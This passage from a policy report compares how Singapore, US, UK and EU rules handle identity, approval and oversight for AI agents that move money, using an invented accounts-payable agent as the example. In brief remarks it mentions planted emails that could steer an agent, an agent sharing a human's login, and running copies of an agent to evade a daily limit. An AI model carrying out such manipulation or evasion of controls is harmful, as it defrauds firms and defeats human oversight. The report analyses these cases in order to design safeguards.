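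The framework is unusual in asking organisations to audit the approvers. IMDA suggests tracking how often people reject or change an agent's actions, how quickly they respond, and whose decisions differ sharply from others'. It says a low rejection rate may signal rubber-stamping, but the rate may also be low because most requests are good, as in the invented queue. An approver who handles all the new suppliers may also look like an outlier. These numbers are a good reason to review someone's work, but IMDA's list doesn't include planted requests.

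The framework's case studies show how companies have interpreted such advice. Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong, uses an agent to run its monthly payroll. Before each run, the human resources director issues a digital credential that specifies which employee records the agent may use, which expenses it may accept, and the most it may transfer in total (base salaries plus a margin). Protected hardware checks each action and blocks any the credential doesn't allow. The same hardware holds the salaries and bank account details, so the agent sees only reference numbers for them.

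This design combines an agent's authority with a human approval given in advance. It works well for payroll because the company knows roughly what it will pay and to whom. A payables department has less predictable bills, so it would need a wider margin, and a fraudster could steal more without exceeding it. Hiding the account numbers protects them from a planted email that the agent reads, but if a fraudster had already changed an employee's bank details in the records, the hardware would presumably pay the fraudster.

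Another case study shows how easily a company can choose the wrong approver. Dayos, a business software firm, sorts its internal IT requests into three tiers by the harm a mistake could do, whether staff could undo it, and whether a human could realistically review each step. In the lowest tier, which makes up 60% of requests, the agent works alone and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. A human engineer must approve each fix in the middle tier, and the agent may not touch the top tier, which includes changes to permissions. The middle tier includes updates to the chart of accounts, the list of categories a company uses in its books. An accountant should decide whether such an update is right, because an engineer can confirm only that it will work. IMDA says that overseers need expertise in what they review.

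The case studies contain no figures on how many bad actions the controls stopped, so they are better as examples than as evidence.

### NIST's project

NIST's identity project is preparing guidance and imposes no requirements. The draft by Booth, Fisher and colleagues proposes to show how firms can use products already on the market to apply existing identity standards to agents, and then to publish a practical guide.

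The draft mostly consists of questions, including whether an agent's identity should be permanent or change with the task, how firms should issue and revoke the agent's keys, how an agent can prove that it has authority to act for somebody, and how to make logs tamper-proof. Another question, on human approval, is how to bind an agent's identity to a person's so that systems can verify that a human authorised an action.

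NIST took comments on the draft in early 2026, and its staff have since argued publicly that every agent should have its own identifier and credentials. NIST has not yet published the guide. Once it does, auditors may use the guide as a benchmark, as they do with other NIST publications, so it could influence firms that are not legally required to follow it.

### The United States

FINRA, which oversees US broker-dealers (firms that trade securities for clients or for themselves), warns in its *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report*, published in December 2025, that AI agents may act without human approval, exceed the authority the user intended, and take so many steps that their actions become hard to trace. It suggests that firms consider where to keep a human in the loop and how to track what agents do. The report creates no new duties, but FINRA's existing Rule 3110 requires members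 to supervise their business and assign every registered person to a supervisor. An agent can't register, so the rule covers it only as part of the business that the firm must supervise.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, covers broker-dealers that can send orders directly to an exchange or that let customers do so. These firms must have automatic controls that block orders before they reach the market if the orders exceed preset credit or capital limits or look like mistakes. Only people and accounts the firm has approved in advance may have access. The firm must have direct and exclusive control over these safeguards, with a few narrow exceptions, and its chief executive must certify them every year.

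For trading, this rule comes close to requiring a policy check outside the agent. It applies to an order whether a person, a script or an agent sent it, and it doesn't require a human to approve each order. The firm must approve whoever gets access, but the rule doesn't require an agent to have a different login from the trader who runs it. It doesn't cover payments to suppliers.

Internal-control law applies to ordinary companies if they are listed in the United States. Since 1977, US securities law has required these companies to have controls that give reasonable assurance that transactions follow "management's general or specific authorization". Section 302 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 also makes the chief executive and the finance chief certify the company's reports and take responsibility for its controls. Section 404 makes management assess the company's controls over financial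 reporting every year, and at larger companies an outside auditor must also give an opinion on them.

The 1977 wording fits agents well. If the invented company were listed in the United States, ap-agent-07's limit of €10,000 per invoice would be a general authorization and Omar's approval of the €48,200 would be a specific one. Neither law requires an agent to have its own identity or a human to approve payments above some amount. But an auditor testing whether the agent had stayed within its authority would need to know which payments it had made. If the agent had used Dana's login, the company would have to identify those payments some other way.

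### The United Kingdom and the European Union

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority said in September 2025 that it didn't plan to introduce extra rules for AI and would rely on its existing ones. The most relevant is the Senior Managers regime, which applies to banks, insurers and most other firms it regulates. Each firm must record which senior manager is responsible for which part of the business. If the firm breaks a rule in a manager's area, the regulator can act against that manager if they didn't take reasonable steps to prevent it.

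A UK bank therefore needs someone with real power to answer for its payments, which is better than a junior employee's name on a form. But the regime identifies the manager, not the agent. It also doesn't require a human to approve particular payments, though a manager who let an agent send large payments unchecked might struggle to show that she had taken reasonable steps.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, the best-known rule on human oversight, requires the makers of "high-risk" AI systems to design them so that people can understand their limits, override their output and stop them. It also mentions automation bias. Article 26 requires organisations that use such a system to assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it.

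Both articles apply only to high-risk systems, and the Act lists just two high-risk uses that are specific to finance. One is assessing individuals' creditworthiness, except where the AI is used to detect fraud. The other is assessing risk and setting prices for individuals' life and health insurance. An agent that pays suppliers does neither. If a lender's agent scored a loan applicant and then paid out the loan, Article 14 would cover the scoring, but the payment on its own isn't a listed use.

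The high-risk duties also haven't started. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to listed uses such as credit scoring.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act has something like a maker-checker rule for remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. With some exceptions, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, but the Act has no equivalent rule for financial transactions.

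Two other EU laws are closer to the invented case. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. Its detailed rules on access require firms to uniquely identify the people and systems that use their information, give each employee a separate account, and limit shared accounts as far as possible. The rules don't mention AI agents, but a bank's payment agent very likely counts as such a system. A bank that let its agent share a login with two other programs, or use an employee's, would struggle to show that it met the rules.

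EU payment law requires banks and other payment providers to check a customer's identity for electronic payments using at least two kinds of evidence: something only the customer knows, such as a password; something only the customer has, such as a phone; or a physical feature, such as a fingerprint. For online payments, the authentication code must be tied to a specific amount and payee, and changing either invalidates it. The hash that ties Omar's approval to one payment works similarly.

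The rule assumes a human customer, but it can't always ensure that one is present. An agent with the customer's password and access to her text messages might produce two kinds of evidence by itself. The rule also exempts dedicated corporate payment systems if regulators are satisfied that they are at least as secure. The invented company may well use such a system, in which case the law wouldn't require Omar to authenticate each payment.

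### How the rules compare

| Instrument | Binding? | Whom it covers | Separate identity for an agent | Human approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAS guidelines | No, but MAS considers compliance | Financial firms in Singapore | None reported; an inventory names accountable people | Oversight in proportion to risk |
| IMDA framework | No | Anyone deploying agents | Recommended | Recommended for high-stakes, irreversible or unusual actions |
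| NIST project | No | Nobody yet | Staff favour it; guide in preparation | Asks how to link it to the agent |
| FINRA's 2026 report | No | US broker-dealers | Suggests tracking agents' actions | Suggests deciding where it is needed |
| SEC market access rule | Yes | Broker-dealers with market access | Not specified; access only for approved people and accounts | Not for each order |
| US internal-control law | Yes | Companies listed in the US | Not specified | Management's general or specific authorization |
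| UK Senior Managers regime | Yes | Most regulated UK financial firms | Not specified; names a responsible manager | Not specified |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Yes, when its duties start | High-risk AI systems | Not specified | People must be able to override and stop the system |
| EU DORA access rules | Yes | EU financial firms | Required for "systems"; agents not mentioned | Not for each payment |
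| EU payment authentication | Yes | Payment providers | Not specified | Customer authenticates, with a corporate exception |

None of the binding rules in the table explicitly requires an AI agent to have its own identity, though DORA probably does so implicitly for financial firms in the EU. Elsewhere, a firm could in principle comply by keeping a traceable record, for example by matching the payment system's log with the agent's own. This is fragile because the agent's log may be missing or wrong when someone needs it.

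The instruments are more consistent on accountability. Where they address it, they hold the firm and its people accountable, and none lets a firm escape a duty on the grounds that software made the decision. They also emphasize whether someone can stop or limit the system, but put much less emphasis on whether the person who approves an action has the time and information to do it properly. IMDA's voluntary framework goes furthest on this last point.

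Rules written for human staff are awkward to apply when an employee also runs an agent. For example, FDIC examiners check for people with more than one set of credentials. If the invented company were a US bank, they could object that Dana controls both her own login and ap-agent-07's. Taken literally, the check would discourage banks from giving their agents separate identities. Treating Dana and her agent as one party for approvals would serve the check's purpose, but it would help if the examiners' guide said so.

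Rules written for ordinary software tend to assume that a program will keep doing the same thing once a firm has tested and approved it. But a vendor can update an agent's model overnight. The firm needs to know before the agent makes its next payment, and an annual certificate or assessment is too slow for that.

### Detailed rules or broad principles

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) has chosen a principles-based approach. According to The Business Times, MAS reported strong support for this approach from respondents to its consultation. That support is some evidence in its favor, but firms tend to like rules that leave them more choice.

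The best argument for principles over detailed rules is that nobody yet knows enough to write good detailed rules. IMDA acknowledges that current identity systems have trouble with agents that serve several users or create sub-agents, and that the industry is still developing standards. A law that specified today's technology could force firms to keep using it after something better appears.

A detailed rule can also do harm by requiring too much. If the law required a human to approve every payment an agent makes, the larger invented company's approvers would need 400 hours a day to review its agents' 4,000 daily payments at six minutes each. The company would hire dozens of approvers, stop using agents, or let people approve requests without reviewing them, which would be by far the cheapest option.

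But principles are easy to satisfy on paper. A bank could cite Omar and his 84 requests as its human oversight, and a regulator would have to argue about whether this was adequate. Smaller firms without specialist staff may want to be told what to do. Norberto de Andrade, an AI policy adviser whom Tan quotes, also points out that regulators sometimes back guidance such as codes of practice with enforcement.

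Detailed rules seem better suited to identity than to approval. A regulator could require that any agent able to move money has its own credentials and a named owner, and that the firm logs whom the agent acted for. An examiner could check most of this in a day, and it doesn't depend on a particular technology. The right threshold for human approval varies much more, depending on the size of the firm, the kind of payment and how many requests its approvers can handle. A regulator could let the firm choose the threshold but ask for evidence that approvers catch bad requests.

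Even a short rule on identity would have to define what counts as one agent. Otherwise the invented company could get around ap-agent-07's daily limit by running more copies. The rule would need to make copies with the same owner and purpose share a single limit.
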